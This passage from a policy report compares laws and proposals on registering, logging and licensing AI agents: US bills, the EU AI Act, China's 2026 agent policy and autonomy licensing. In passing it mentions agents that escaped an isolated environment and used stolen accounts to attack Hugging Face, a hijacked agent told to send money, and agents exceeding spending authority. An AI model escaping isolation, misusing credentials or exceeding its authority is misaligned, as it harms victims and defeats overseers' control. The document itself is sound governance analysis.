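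To see what an inventory involves, imagine a contractor with 2,000 employees. Its security staff search its software purchases, its access keys and the traffic from its network to the companies that host AI models. They find 140 agents, of which the company has approved 90. Employees started 30 of the others with their own accounts, and 15 came inside suppliers' software. Nobody can explain the last five, so the staff cut off their access and investigate them first. (The numbers are invented.)

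The search would probably miss some agents. An agent that runs on a supplier's computers may look like any other online service, and one that imitates Chrome looks like an employee browsing the web. The staff may also count several agents as one if they share an access key. They would have to decide what to list, and here too deployments seem more practical than running copies.

A digital signature can prove that an agent's software came from a certain supplier and that nobody has altered it since. The supplier could still have misstated which model is inside or how well it tested the agent.

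Singapore's 2025 security guidance uses the term "trusted agent registry". Such a registry lists agents that others can rely on, which for the contractor would be the 90 approved ones. The inventory has to include all 140, because the security staff are mostly interested in the other 50. The two work best together, because staff can then look into any agent that is in the inventory but not in the registry.

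An inventory is of little use to outsiders such as the railway, which cannot consult the travel firm's list. The two bills therefore complement each other more than they compete.

| | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Stop Rogue AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who keeps the list | The FTC | Each organisation |
| What it lists | Providers of consumer agents that use large platforms' interfaces | Every agent on the organisation's systems |
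| Who has to comply | Those providers, including people who run an agent for themselves | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for others |
| Who keeps the logs | The agent, for its user | The organisation |
| What happens to an unlisted agent | The platform may shut it out, and the provider may face a fine | The organisation can investigate it and cut off its access |

### Who supports the inventory bill

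Three companies and two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, back the Stop Rogue AI Act. All three companies could profit from it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, including tools for watching what runs on a company's systems. GoDaddy sells domain names and web hosting. Infoblox sells software that manages and protects the domain name system, the internet's directory for turning names into addresses. (Palo Alto Networks' statement calls the bill the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, which seems to be another name for it.)

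Infoblox particularly welcomes standards built on "existing internet infrastructure like the domain name system". The company has an obvious interest in that choice, but the choice also has practical advantages. The travel firm could publish its agent's public key under its own domain name, and any website could then use the key to check the agent's signature, without a new registry or one vendor's proprietary system. The check would show that whoever controls the domain vouches for the agent, but not who that is, since almost anyone can buy a domain. A victim would still need something like the registry that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose.

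GoDaddy wants open standards for knowing which agent is acting and "who stands behind it". Such standards would go beyond an organisation's private inventory and come closer to an identifier that outsiders can check. If NIST wrote the standards that way, the Stop Rogue AI Act could supply some of the technology that Goodman finds missing from Warner's bill. But the two bills' deadlines for NIST don't fit together well. Warner's bill would give NIST 180 days for its protocols, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would give it a year for its standards.

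Both bills would also make organisations wait. If the FTC took the full year the draft allows for its regulations, and then the full 180 days to evaluate the first registrations, the register would have its first evaluated entries about 18 months after the bill became law. Agents changed a great deal in the 18 months before the bill's introduction, so a standard that describes them in detail could be out of date by the time it appears.

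### Where the bills stand

The AI AGENT Act is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which received it on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record lists Warner as the only sponsor. The Stop Rogue AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Axios reported on it on 3 September, and Gottheimer's office says it was introduced on 9 September. Neither bill appears to have reached a committee vote.

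If the bills do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Axios reported in September that other AI bills had made little progress in this Congress, and that American officials were urging other G20 governments to regulate AI lightly. Warner has pursued the idea since 2019, when he first proposed a bill to make large social media platforms open up to outside services. Congress never adopted that bill.

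## Registration, logs and incident reports under the European Union's AI Act

Neither American bill has become law, but the European Union has had a general law on AI since August 2024. Its AI Act requires certain systems to keep logs and be listed in an EU database, and the companies behind them to report serious incidents. Lawmakers wrote these rules before agents were in wide use, and the 2024 text does not mention agents. The same rules therefore apply to an agent as to any other AI system with the same purpose. Most of the requirements have not yet taken effect, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

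### How an agent becomes high-risk

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. Almost any AI agent meets this definition. But the duties to keep logs, register systems and report incidents apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

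An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a product that an outside body must check before sale under product safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of such a product. Second, it is high-risk if its use falls under Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III matters more for the agents discussed so far.

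The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The system's autonomy does not affect the classification. An agent that only buys train tickets is not high-risk, even if it spends a company's money for a week without supervision, but a simple program that ranks job applicants is.

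A provider can decide for itself that its Annex III system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it only converts CVs into a standard format. The provider must document this judgement. The exception never covers systems that profile people, for example by using personal data to predict how well someone will perform at work.

### What the Act means by "provider" and "deployer"

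A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

These meanings are narrower than the ones used so far. The travel firm that offers a ticket-buying agent to its customers has been called a deployer up to this point, but under the Act it is normally the provider if the agent carries its name. A customer who uses the agent to book a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer. The developer of the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a third role with its own duties.

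### A hiring agent and a general assistant

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and sends rejections to the weakest. A chain of shops uses it for 400 applications a month. Another company sells a general assistant that can use a person's inbox, calendar and payment card to book travel and send email. Annex III covers hiring but not travel or email.

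| Duty | Software firm (provider of the hiring agent) | Shops (deployer of the hiring agent) | Provider of the general assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build in automatic logging | Yes | No | No |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Those it controls | Those it controls | No |
| Register in the EU database | Yes | No, but a public authority would have to | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, to the authorities | Must tell the provider, then the authorities | No, though the model's developer may have to |

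**Logs.** Under Article 12, the hiring agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people notice when the system becomes risky or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For hiring systems, it leaves the contents to the provider and to technical standards. A log of times, scores and decisions might be enough to comply, even though an investigator would also want the text the agent read. Article 12 also does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

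Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months of logs may be too little to reveal a bias that emerges slowly. If the shops start using the agent in January 2028 and nobody suspects a problem until a year later, the logs for the first 2,400 of 4,800 applications may already have been deleted. A regulator could argue that the appropriate period for hiring is longer than six months, but the Act does not specify a period for hiring.

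Before selling the hiring agent, the software firm must register itself and the agent in the Commission's EU database. The entry gives the firm's contact details, the agent's name and purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. Because the Act requires registration by product, a rejected applicant could look up the agent but could not find out from the database which private employers use it. Those employers must, however, tell applicants that they use such a system. Entries for law enforcement and migration are not public.

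Registration does not involve official approval. For hiring agents, the provider itself assesses whether the product meets the Act's requirements. Authorities can later order the provider to withdraw the agent from the market, a stronger power than deleting an entry from a register.

**Incidents.** A serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving the system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

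- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several member states.

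Suppose a manager at the shops notices on 8 January 2029 that the agent has rejected almost every applicant over 55. Age discrimination in hiring breaches EU law, so the shops must tell the software firm immediately and then the authorities. The firm must report by 23 January, though it may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the agent in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

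The deadline depends on someone noticing the problem, so an employer that never compares its rejections by age may have nothing to report. Article 26 requires the shops to monitor the agent on the basis of the provider's instructions, so whether they make such comparisons depends largely on whether the instructions tell them to.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) published a draft that September.

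### How far the Act reaches the general assistant

If the general assistant emails a medical letter to the wrong colleague or books ten hotel rooms instead of one, Article 73 does not require its provider to report the error. Data protection law may require a report about the letter, but not about the rooms.

The assistant's provider does have transparency duties under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026. It must design the assistant so that people who deal with it directly know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. It must also mark generated text in a way that software can detect. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. The marking is a very basic agent identifier, since a hotel can use it to detect that an AI wrote a message but not to find out which agent sent it or for whom.

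The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If the assistant ran on such a model, a very harmful failure could lead to a report, but only if the model's developer heard about the failure and connected it to the model.

The assistant could also become high-risk without any change to its software. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May. Under these, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if that material suggests such uses are feasible. For example, if the terms of service forbid use in hiring but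 the instructions explain how to sort job applications in an inbox, the provider would probably have the same duties as the software firm.

### When a firm that adapts an agent becomes its provider

Under Article 25, a firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes another system, including a general-purpose one, high-risk by changing its purpose.

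Suppose a recruitment agency buys the general assistant, gives it instructions for scoring CVs and connects it to a database of applicants. The agency then becomes the provider of a hiring agent. Before using the agent, the agency must prepare technical documents, assess whether the agent complies with the Act, and register it. The maximum fine for failing to meet a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of the agency's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small firm.

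The agency did not need to train a model or write much code. A manager arguably changes the assistant's purpose in the same way with a one-sentence instruction to read 200 applications and reject the unpromising ones. The manager's employer could become a provider without knowing it, and an authority would be unlikely to find out unless an applicant complained.

The original provider must give the new provider technical documents, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out this list and made breaches punishable by fines. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

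Providers of general assistants therefore have two reasons to exclude use in hiring in their terms. The exclusion can keep their product out of the high-risk category, and it can free them from having to help anyone who ignores it. This seems fair to the provider, but it leaves applicants dealing with an agency that is legally responsible for a system it may not understand.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

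The high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product safety law. It said it did so because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

The postponement covers the rules on classification, logging and log retention, but not those on registration or incident reports, which are in other parts of the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. Formally, providers of high-risk systems already have to report incidents and register, but these duties will probably have little practical effect until the article that determines which systems are high-risk applies, in December 2027 at the earliest.

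Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the software firm begins selling its hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. This could be a large loophole for most software. It may matter less for agents, because companies often replace the underlying model, which would presumably count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

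The Omnibus also shortened the database entry for Annex III systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for that judgement or list the countries where the system is available. The Commission had proposed ending registration for these systems, but the political deal of May 2026 "reinstated" it, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, and the final law keeps it.

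If the software firm claimed that its agent only did preparatory work for a human recruiter, the public could still see which exception the firm relied on, but not its reasoning. Authorities can request the full assessment, but journalists and trade unions, who might be the first to question such a claim, can't. The saving for companies looks small, since they must write the full assessment anyway.

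The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of technologies used to define what outside assessors are qualified to check, but it creates no separate duties for agents.

### The open-source exemption

The Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a practice that the Act prohibits, or fall under the transparency duties in Article 50. This exemption does not affect the rules on logs, registration and incidents, because those rules cover only high-risk systems. They still apply to an open-source hiring agent, for example, and would not apply to a general assistant even if it were not open-source.

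A company that publishes a free hiring agent is therefore its provider and has the same duties as the software firm. A hobbyist who publishes one non-commercially may avoid these duties, because the Act's definition of placing a product on the market requires a commercial activity.

The Act gives more relief to people who publish components. Anyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system must sign an agreement with its provider about the information and help the provider will need, unless the part is a tool or component that the supplier publishes under an open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A firm that builds a hiring agent on open-source scaffolding may therefore have to rely on the public documentation, but it remains fully responsible for the result.

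Developers who release open-weight models under free and open-source licences have lighter documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they must report serious incidents like any other developer of a systemic-risk model, even though they can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to agents but argue that it fits them badly. In their view, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which can change after registration. The database entry for the hiring agent would describe its intended purpose but would not show that one employer let it only rank applicants while another let it reject them.

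Their criticism of the Act's performance standards draws on an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but accuracy is hard to define for a task that involves hundreds of decisions and has no single right answer.

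Gardhouse and colleagues also find the duties on deployers too light, given that deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions. They think the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out the recommended oversight measures, although it requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. This reading may be too strict, because deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system, and a court could well decide that these duties cover the oversight measures in the instructions.

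They object to the incident rules because harm from an agent can have several causes, spread across different companies. Suppose the hiring agent uses another company's tool to read CVs, and the tool drops foreign qualifications. The toolmaker is neither provider nor deployer, so the software firm depends on its contract to get the information it needs. This makes the cause hard to find, but it should not prevent a report, because a reasonable likelihood that the agent was involved is enough. A bigger weakness is that the firm must investigate but, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, has no specific duty to report its findings. The voluntary code of practice for the most capable models asks for more structured reports.

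Otsuka and colleagues identify another gap in the Act, which does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it. If the general assistant spends €3,000 when its user allowed €300, the Act does not settle who bears the loss.

The Commission says its existing categories cover agents. In a published answer quoted by Gardhouse and colleagues, it says that an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system. Its draft guidelines would also address part of the problem by preventing providers from avoiding the high-risk rules just by giving a versatile agent a vague purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification and consider the code of practice comparatively comprehensive, because it asks developers to test models with tools and scaffolding and to keep reassessing the risks after release.

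These points show more about whether the Act covers agents than about whether its duties work for them. Standards could fix some of the problems without a new law, for example by requiring a hiring agent's log to include its permissions and the text it read. But standards could not extend the logging rules to the travel and email assistant, which is excluded because the Act classifies systems by purpose.

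Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the authorities have the staff to enforce the Act. In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 employees for all its work, while METR had 30 for the much narrower task of evaluating risks from the most advanced models. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. Germany's draft law provided for 100 full-time posts at its national authority, which would also have to advise companies and supervise trials.

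They recommend that one central body pool the information companies already submit under the Act. They also recommend continuously monitoring how agents behave in use, citing the 2024 visibility proposal that Kolt co-wrote. They discuss laws in California and New York that impose duties on large AI developers instead of classifying each system by its use. This approach would avoid arguments about an agent's intended purpose, but it would miss small firms like the recruitment agency.

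## China's 2026 policy on agent registration and filing

China has a policy specifically for AI agents, whereas the EU's AI Act treats them like any other AI system. Three government bodies issued the Chinese policy, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* of 8 May 2026: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

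Much of the document promotes the use of agents. Half of its 38 numbered items describe uses the government wants to encourage, such as factory scheduling, tutoring and preparing court documents. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for agents, smart devices and similar products. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official presents the Opinions as a step in that programme. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way" and includes a full English translation.

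### What a registration platform would do

The three bodies propose to "explore" creating registration platforms for agents. A platform would manage each agent's digital identity, let others search for agents, and publish declarations of what each agent can do. People could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, which interface protocols it uses and which compliance certificates it holds. Such a platform would combine a register, an agent card and a business directory. The Opinions do not specify who would run the platforms or whether registration would be mandatory.

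On 26 June, China announced GB/Z 185-2026, a set of national standards that fills in some of the technical detail. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the standards work. Suppose the travel firm from the earlier sections operates in China. It applies to a registration service provider, which verifies the ticket-buying agent, opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials. The firm then publishes a description of what the agent does. If a hotel chain wants to sell package holidays, its agent can find this description through a discovery service, and the two agents check each other's credentials before they exchange anything. If the ticket agent starts booking the wrong trains, the provider can suspend its code and later reactivate or revoke it.

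The check before every interaction would make suspension effective. Neither Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu's registry nor Warner's bill ensures this. But the Chinese standards are currently guiding documents, so they only have this effect among companies that follow them. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies, reports that the national standards agency plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot organisations have tested them. Any agent operating in China might then need a Chinese code. Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom were among the organisations that became pilot users of the related interconnection protocol in December 2025, according to 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*.

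MIIT says each code belongs to exactly one agent, but does not say whether "one agent" means a product, a deployment or a running copy. A product or deployment seems more likely, because a provider would struggle to verify every copy.

China has already begun to register robots. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that can give each humanoid robot an identity lasting from manufacture to recycling. The national identity code has 29 digits, according to CGTN (2026). Robots are much easier to register than software because nobody can instantly copy a robot or split it in two. No equivalent national platform for software agents appears to have opened yet.

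### Three classes of decision

The Opinions also call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

The Opinions give no examples. The ticket-buying agent might compare fares on its own, buy a ticket once the user has authorised the purchase, and never be able to raise its own spending limit. Geopolitechs lists harder cases, including deleting files, emailing customers, approving loans and controlling industrial equipment. The Opinions do not specify who must assign each of these to a class.

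It is also unclear how a user can have the final say over something the agent has already done. If the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket by itself, the user can't undo the purchase even if they find out a second later. The principle seems to require either that the user authorise irreversible actions beforehand or, much more weakly, that the user be able to withdraw the agent's permission for next time.

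For important uses, the three bodies want to explore using blockchain and similar technologies to make an agent's behaviour verifiable and traceable. A blockchain would have much the same strengths and limits as the hash chain described earlier. The Opinions do not specify what a log must contain or how long it must be kept.

### Sensitive sectors and everyday uses

The proposed system has two tiers. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulator would decide where companies may use agents, and apply measures such as filing (giving the authorities information about a product or service), testing and product recalls. For entertainment, office work and other lower-risk uses, the government would rely on companies' own assessments, information reporting, platforms' rules and industry self-regulation.

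The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but they probably include health care, transport, media and public security, where the Opinions support mandatory standards. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment of finance, energy, government services and the courts. As in the EU, a general office assistant would probably get the lighter treatment, however autonomous it was.

The power to recall an agent is most useful when one company hosts it, because the company can withdraw or repair every copy in an afternoon. It cannot do that with open-source software that people have downloaded. The Opinions encourage open-source agent projects but do not address this problem.

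Industry groups have started to write their own rules. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on agents and personal information that involved Baidu and other companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports on a broader convention that 20 organisations launched on 4 November, with commitments on verifying agents, security and users' privacy. A research institute under MIIT led the group, which included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. The convention is self-regulation, but companies may take it more seriously than a purely private pledge because of its link to the ministry.

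The lighter tier also reflects a judgement about risk. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents wrongly assume the agents have unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. The attack on Hugging Face two months later is evidence against this view, because limits on the agents' own accounts would not have stopped them from using stolen accounts.

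### What the text requires

Few of these measures create a duty for a company. The wording mostly tells officials what to study, support or set up.

| Measure | Wording in translation | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration platforms | "Explore the creation" of them | Officials, by studying the idea |
| Traceable behaviour in key uses | "Explore the use of blockchain and related technologies" | Officials and researchers |
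| Three classes of decision | "Clearly define" the boundaries and permissions | Unstated |
| Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | Authorities "shall" choose permitted uses and apply the measures under existing law and standards | Regulators |
| Self-assessment and reporting for everyday uses | Achieve "efficient governance" through them | Companies and platforms, with no penalty for failing to do so |
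| Credit ratings for companies that make or distribute agents | "Voluntary" | Industry organisations |

The line on sensitive sectors comes closest to a requirement, but it applies to regulators. A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic agent cannot tell from the Opinions what to file, with whom or by when. It would have to wait for the health authorities to issue rules or consult existing ones.

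### The claim that the Opinions took effect on 15 July

The translated text of the Opinions has no effective date and no penalties. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the government's website, calls the document guidelines and mentions no later start. Asked what would happen next, the CAC official spoke of improving supporting policies and monitoring progress, and did not mention a date when companies would have to comply. Two sources therefore appear to be mistaken. Nair's *China activates world’s first national AI agent governance framework* describes the Opinions as one of two "binding regulations" that China activated on 15 July 2026, and Captain Compliance's *China Tightens the Reins on AI* gives the same effective date.

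The other regulation Nair mentions did take effect that day. It covers AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the regulation, includes an order number, numbered articles and a stated effective date of 15 July. These are features of a binding rule, and the Opinions lack them.

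Events in the news made the two easy to confuse. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had announced they would shut down the "agent" features of Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots, on 15 July. These features were personalised chatbots, and some users complained about losing long-term companions. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) also connects the shutdown to the rules on humanlike services. The ticket-buying agent could have kept operating as before.

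The Opinions could still lead to binding rules. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI legislation.

### Filing duties that already apply

Some agents already fall under older rules. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) that under a rule from March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms must file them with the authorities and carry out a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise the public. Rules from January 2023 on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, sound, images and virtual characters, extend filing to the companies that supply the technology. Rules from August 2023 on generative AI services contain a similar duty.

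A travel agent that ranks hotels probably falls within the 2022 rules, which cover search, ranking and shopping recommendations. Its provider must not use a customer's habits to charge them an unreasonably different price. The provider has to file only if the service could influence public opinion. An assistant that summarises the news and posts on social media probably could, while a hotel finder could hardly do so. The filing describes an algorithm, so it would not help a bank work out which agent had sent a payment, or for whom.

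The rules on humanlike services add another filing duty. Providers must assess safety and report to the provincial cyberspace authority before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion*. An AI companion that also shops for its user would therefore face stricter rules than an agent that only shops, even if both spent the same amount.

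### The July security guidelines and later drafts

On 1 July, TC260, China's national committee for information security standards, issued guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents built on large models. Digital Policy Alert's *China* records that the public consultation lasted only from 31 March to 15 April. The guidelines cover use from assessment and preparation to suspension, and call for a security assessment before an agent goes into service, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026).

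They fill a gap in the Opinions because they address the travel firm as well as regulators. But TC260 is a standards committee and cannot fine anyone, so skipping the assessment probably does not by itself break the law. A regulator investigating a data leak could still ask why the firm skipped it. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng makes a similar point about the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September, which pays more attention to agents than earlier versions did. He says the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

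TC260 published another draft on 29 July, on the security of interactions between agents, and took comments until 12 August. The draft is for companies that provide agents or tools for them, according to USITO (2026). More drafts may follow, since a Chinese standards body has proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The proposal is in a 90-page report on agent safety that describes 11 threats.

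### A basis for trust or a means of surveillance

MIIT presents identity codes as the basis for trust between agents. Without them, a company cannot tell whose agent it is dealing with or what the agent may do, and every pair of companies has to build its own connection. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports the state broadcaster's similar argument that one identity system for all agents makes dealings between them more secure and cheaper.

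When a phone with a built-in Doubao agent went on sale, many of China's largest apps blocked it within days. According to Lawfare, the agent could see the whole screen and tap it like a person, and banks could not tell its actions from the user's. An identity code would help the banks only if the phone attached it to each action.

The surveillance argument comes from human rights groups and researchers, whose comments here are about China's national internet ID for people, not about agents. Shane Yi of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) says in the group's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* that authorities who can revoke a person's certificate can "effectively erase" that person's online existence. Xiao Qiang, who studies internet freedom at Berkeley, calls the system "an infrastructure of digital totalitarianism" in Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on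 private FRT while consolidating Beijing’s digital rule*. The free-speech organisation Article 19 has joined CHRD in criticising the ID system.

Parts of the criticism would also apply to agent registration. A registration provider could suspend or revoke an agent's code, and credential checks before each interaction could leave a record of who dealt with whom. The Opinions also call for agents' behaviour to comply with "mainstream societal values", so an agent might lose its code for what it wrote as well as for fraud. Neither the Opinions nor MIIT's explanation limits which officials may consult the records, whereas the private registries described earlier would keep owners' names sealed.

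An agent's code does not necessarily identify the person using it. If a travel firm has one code for an agent that serves 10,000 customers, the code reveals little about any of them. But if each customer's personal assistant has its own code, whoever holds the records could track that customer almost as closely as with an internet ID. A mandatory standard would have to specify which of these kinds of agent China will register.

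## Proposals to license agents by their level of autonomy

Several American and European proposals would classify agents by their autonomy and set stricter requirements for those that act with less supervision. Such a rule could cover highly autonomous agents that the EU's AI Act leaves out because of their purpose. China's policy would instead classify an agent's decisions by who is allowed to make them.

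*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people increase as users give agents more control, and concludes that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Licensing would be less strict, because it would let some companies run such agents under conditions.

### The Autonomy Passport

In *AI Agents* (2025), a report for the Center for AI Policy, Joe Kwon asked the United States Congress to create an "Autonomy Passport". The Center, a small advocacy group, closed soon afterwards for lack of money, according to Kraus in *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

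Before releasing an agent with advanced capabilities "such as handling money, controlling devices, or running code", a company would have to register it in a federal system. The entry would cover what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it and whom to contact in an emergency.

High-capability agents would also have to run within software limits that allow only pre-approved actions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, could quickly suspend an agent that caused problems. A qualified person, such as a doctor, compliance officer or power grid engineer, would have to approve beforehand any action that could endanger life, move a large sum or alter critical infrastructure.

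Suppose the travel firm from the earlier sections registers its ticket-buying agent (the details are invented). The firm declares that the agent can pay by card on railway websites, that it made 480 correct bookings in 500 trials, and that an engineer is on call at night. The agent is approved to search for, buy and cancel tickets. If an attacker hijacks it and tells it to send money to a stranger, the software should refuse, because transfers are not approved. But if the agent buys 300 tickets that nobody wants, the software would not block the purchases, because buying tickets is approved. Someone at the firm or at CISA would have to notice and stop the agent.

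Human approval has limits too. A compliance officer who must approve 400 transfers in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to spot a wrong account number, but not to find out whether an investment fund is real.

The Passport is a register, and it may also be a licence, depending on who approves the list of actions. The Center's summary of the report does not specify this. If the company writes its own list, the Passport is a register with a power to stop the agent in an emergency. If a federal official must accept the list before release, the Passport is in effect a licence, because the company needs permission to start and can lose it later.

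CISA's power to suspend agents would be a large change for the agency. A week after the Center's report, the R Street Institute proposed a smaller role for CISA, consisting of channels for sharing information and tools for reducing security risks, in *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing ‘agentic’ AI deployment risks*. In practice CISA has stayed closer to this role. Enterprise Security Tech reported in 2026 that CISA and partner agencies had issued guidance urging organisations to keep a registry of their active agents and give each one only the access it needs, but the guidance is advisory and CISA cannot suspend the agents of organisations that ignore it.

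### What "running code" would cover

The trigger for registration is very broad in some directions and leaves gaps in others.

| Agent | Does it meet the trigger? | What it does without supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot that runs ten lines of code to draw a chart | Yes, it runs code | Very little |
| Coding assistant that asks before each command | Yes, it runs code | Very little |
| Coding agent that works overnight on a company's live systems | Yes, it runs code | A great deal |
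| Hiring agent that ranks and rejects applicants | Probably not | A great deal |

An ordinary coding assistant has to run code to check its work, so nearly every such product would need a passport, even if a programmer watched every step. This trigger does not fit well with the Center's stated aim of letting low-risk innovation flourish. The hiring agent might not need one because it handles no money and controls no devices, but the Center's three capabilities are only examples, and a regulator could add others.

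Congress could narrow the trigger to code that runs outside an isolated environment, which would exempt the chatbot's chart and most trial runs. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face started in an environment that was supposed to isolate them, so the exemption would rely on the isolation working.

The licensing requirement depends on an agent's tools, even though the proposal is named after autonomy. A coding assistant that asks permission for each command would therefore be treated the same as one that has the same tools and works unsupervised all night.

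### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on an agent's tools, and autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it processes figures all day without supervision.

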